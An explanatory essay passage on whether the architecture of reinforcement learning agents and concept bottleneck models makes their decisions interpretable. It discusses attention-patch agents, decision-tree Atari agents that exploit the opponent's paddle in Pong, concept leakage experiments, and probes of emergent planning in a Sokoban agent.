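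AlphaZero depends heavily on these learned numbers because it examines relatively few positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, searched 70 million. AlphaZero learned its policy and values from games against itself, and *Reinforcement Learning* warns that training against the current version of an agent can lead to overfitting. In Tamassia and Böhmer's maze, AlphaZero had a correct model but still failed because its values were out of date.

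### Ten positions and no picture

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent whose controller receives only the positions of selected image patches, not the image itself. The agent shrinks the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, an attention calculation distributes a total weight of 1 across all the patches. The agent keeps the ten patches that receive the most weight and passes the coordinates of their centres, 20 numbers in all, to the controller, an LSTM with 16 units.

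The whole agent has 3,667 trainable coefficients. Ordinary training methods struggle with all-or-nothing selections like this one, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many slightly different agents and builds on the ones that score best. In CarRacing, a driving game that counts as solved at 900 points, the agent averaged 914. In DoomTakeCover, a fireball-dodging game that counts as solved at 750, it averaged 1,125.

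This limit is stricter than soft attention's, which gives every cell some weight. If two screens produce the same ten coordinates in the same order, the controller receives the same input from both, whatever else the screens show.

Tang and colleagues then changed the scenery without retraining the agent. For comparison, they ran an earlier agent whose controller receives an encoding trained to reconstruct the whole screen.

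| CarRacing screen | Ten-patch agent | Reconstruction-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 914 | 901 |
| Different colours | 866 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 |
| Red blob near the car | 898 | 446 |

In DoomTakeCover, the ten-patch agent lost at most 17% of its score when tested with higher walls, a new floor or floating text, while the other agent lost about three-quarters. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes suited their method, since none altered the objects that matter.

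Despite the limit, the rest of the screen can still affect the agent, because all 529 patches contribute to the ranking and a change to any of them can alter which ten are selected. When Tang and colleagues replaced the grass in CarRacing with online videos, the agent attended to a cat instead of the road. When they added a second lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the added lane.

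Ten coordinates can also convey about 90 bits, since there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose ten patches in order. The resized screen contains 221,184 bits, but 90 are plenty for steering a car. The coordinates also give the controller indirect information about what the patches contain, because the patches with the most votes typically showed the red and white markers at bends, or fire in DoomTakeCover.

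The highlighted patches can still be hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues trained new agents in a version of CarRacing with random noise in place of the grass. These agents attended only to the noise, yet they averaged 577 points with ten patches and 660 with twenty. The noise covered everything except the road, so the agents may have used its position to locate the road. Someone who saw only the highlighted patches might have concluded that the agents were distracted.

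*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the square patches with proto-objects, image segments that may correspond to objects. This leaves fewer and smaller items to choose from, each with higher-level information than a patch.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

An agent can also receive a list of named facts in place of the screen. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built such agents for nine Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). A program reads the objects and their properties from the console's memory, and hand-written functions compute relations between them, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers. An algorithm then turns the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Skiing, one question is whether the left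 flag is more than 15 pixels away.

Here the names are accurate because no network had to learn the concepts. A number called "distance to the ball" is the distance to the ball in every frame. The trees also played about as well as conventional deep agents in most games. In Pong, the trees scored 17.5 and the deep agents 16.4. In Boxing, the trees scored 69 when people had selected the concepts and 97 without that selection, compared with 90 for the deep agents. The deep agents may have been unusually weak, though. In Kangaroo, they scored 790 under the game settings used for this comparison and 13,297 under older settings, which have no reported scores for the trees.

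When Delfosse and colleagues gave the Pong agent every object on the screen, its tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames, their vertical positions had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can play well by copying the opponent.

To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. Both the tree and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like sensible things to track in Pong. The maps correctly indicated that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they could not show that the agents needed it to find the ball.

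Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The retrained agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. With the opponent off the list, moving its paddle can't affect the agent's choice unless that also changes something still on the list.

The method depends on having the right list. Delfosse and colleagues note that theirs can't describe the maze in Ms. Pacman, which an agent needs to play the game. Outside an emulator, a trained network would also have to detect the objects, and the accuracy of the names would then depend on its training. To imitate such a detector's errors, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels. Agents with a neural network in place of the tree still learned about as well as they did without the errors in every game except Kangaroo.

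### How a concept can contain more than its label

In most concept bottleneck models, a neural network learns the concepts from labelled examples. For example, one network might predict features of a bird, such as its wing colour, and a second might predict the species from those features. This structure suggests that the answer depends only on the listed concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's output can depend on much more than the concept it is named for. They trained a network to recognise fours and fives in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. A second network then had to use those two outputs to judge whether each digit was odd or even. If the outputs had reflected only whether the digit was a four or a five, the second network would have been right 50% of the time, but it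 was right 69% of the time.

The extra information was in the probabilities. If the first network gives a 7 a probability of 0.04 of being a four and gives a 0 a probability of 0.001, both mean "no", but the second network can use the difference to tell the two digits apart. The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also roughly indicates the kind of image. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as a projection that preserves some of the images' structure. The information leaked even though the first network had finished training before the second task began.

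Training both networks together can make the leak much larger, because extra information then lowers the loss. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model had to judge whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. When those two have the same sign, the answer is certain, and otherwise it is equally likely to be yes or no, so the true labels for the two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. The model exceeded 90%, and its two concept outputs carried information about the third number while still predicting their own concepts very well.

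High accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't prevent leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't hurt performance. The paper proposes predicting the answer from the concepts least related to it, once using the true labels and once using the model's outputs. If the outputs predict the answer better, they contain information that the labels don't.

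### What it costs to stop the leak

One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no and train the second network on the true labels. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.001 then both become 0, so the difference between them is lost. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) state in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that such a model cannot leak by definition.

Mahinpei and colleagues had found that even yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than intended. They defined 100 meaningless concepts, each recording on which side of a random boundary an image lies. A network could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time using only the yes-or-no labels, and 92% of the time using probabilities. This conflicts less than it seems to with the paper by Parisini and colleagues, who count only information beyond what the true labels contain, because the true labels in this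 experiment were themselves informative. But someone who took the 78% as evidence that the concepts were relevant to the task would be misled.

Rounding also makes models less accurate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes this to the two networks being unable to exchange information during training. Some designers therefore added a side channel that lets extra information bypass the concepts. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel improves performance but makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

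Another remedy is to change the loss. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the usual loss rewards a component for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. They added such a penalty, and the table shows the effect of the strongest version they tested. "Leakage" is the share of uncertainty about relevant but unlabelled properties that the concept layer removes, beyond what the concepts themselves reveal.

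| Images | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

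For the two sets of simple scenes, the penalty removed all the measured leakage and accuracy collapsed. Most of the ordinary model's success had therefore depended on information outside its list of concepts. For everyday objects, most of the leakage remained, so a penalty limits what a component contains only to the extent that training satisfies it.

The ordinary models also kept information that was useless for their task. In the shape images, for example, the concept layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. A property that someone can decode from a network may therefore have no effect on its answers.

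*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. One model in the paper identifies bird species from 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with very little leakage. Correcting its concepts still improved its answers if training had penalised errors made after all the concepts were corrected. Without that penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

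Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its concepts sensibly. But the gap of nearly 26 percentage points means that many of its correct answers probably depended on the unlabelled numbers, and the list of concepts doesn't show which ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but still considers them useful.

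### From architecture to assurance

The argument that an agent's architecture makes its behaviour understandable needs several premises:

1. The information behind the agent's choices passes through a certain part.
2. The part contains what its name suggests.
3. A person who inspects the part can read everything in it that matters.
4. The agent uses that content in the way the person assumes.
5. All of this stays true in the situations where people need the assurance.
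6. Therefore, inspecting the part reveals why the agent acts as it does.

Anyone with the code can check which information passes through a part. In Mott and colleagues' agent, all information about the current screen passes through the attention layer, except what the agent can infer from its last reward. When MuZero chooses moves from its policy alone, the information it uses to choose them does not pass through its dynamics network.

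A part's contents are certain to match its name only when people wrote the part by hand, as with AlphaZero's rules and the distances in Pong. A trained part needs testing, and reading its labelled outputs may not be enough. In the digit experiment, a probability of 0.04 was visible, but nobody could tell that it helped to separate odd digits from even ones.

A decision tree shows how an agent uses the contents, because the tree chooses the action. In other structures, researchers have to change the contents and observe the behaviour. A result from ordinary play may also not hold in other situations, as happened when the opponent's paddle disappeared. Only the hard limits and the hand-written parts stay the same when the situation changes.

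The conclusion requires every premise, and proving one does not prove the others. In Tang and colleagues' agent, visual information can reach the controller only through the selected patches, but a person watching those patches could still misunderstand why the agent attended to noise.

### Planning without a planner

An agent can also do a job for which it has no named part. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban-playing agent with the same design as Guez and colleagues' agent, with no dynamics network and no search. Simple probes could read from the agent's numbers at each square whether it would later step there or push a box away, and in which direction. Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and edited those numbers to mark the short route as unused. The agent took the long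 route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits. For routes along which it pushed a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move. In a similar agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the connections between squares encode how each move changes a position, which is part of what a dynamics network is supposed to learn. These connections can also erase the end of a plan that runs into an obstacle, so that another can replace it. These results are better evidence of planning than the name "dynamics network" because they include interventions. They come mainly from Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

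### A place to look

Without relying on the whole argument from architecture, defenders of built-in structure can say that even an imperfect part gives investigators a place to look and makes interventions easy. He and colleagues could compare MuZero's predicted rewards with real ones because the dynamics network is a separate component they could run on its own. Mott and colleagues could cut off the dim cells by changing a few weights. In Pong, removing the opponent from the agent's input took one change to a list.

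The Sokoban work supports this defence too. The network's layers have the same 8 by 8 layout as the board, so Bush and colleagues guessed that information about a square would be stored at the matching position. The wiring did not guarantee this, but the guess was right, and including the neighbouring positions hardly improved the probes. It also helped that the agent had no parts named for planning, so the researchers could not limit their search to them.

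But an easy intervention can change more than the researcher intends. Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, where the output for tumour grade might also encode whether the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrected the grade could then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary concept models sometimes made more errors when people corrected several concepts.

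Even so, Delfosse and colleagues probably would not have found the Pong result without the tree. Researchers had published similar heat maps of Pong agents in 2018, with both paddles and the ball highlighted. But no one knew that the agents depended on the opponent's paddle until the tree gave Delfosse and colleagues a reason to hide that paddle.
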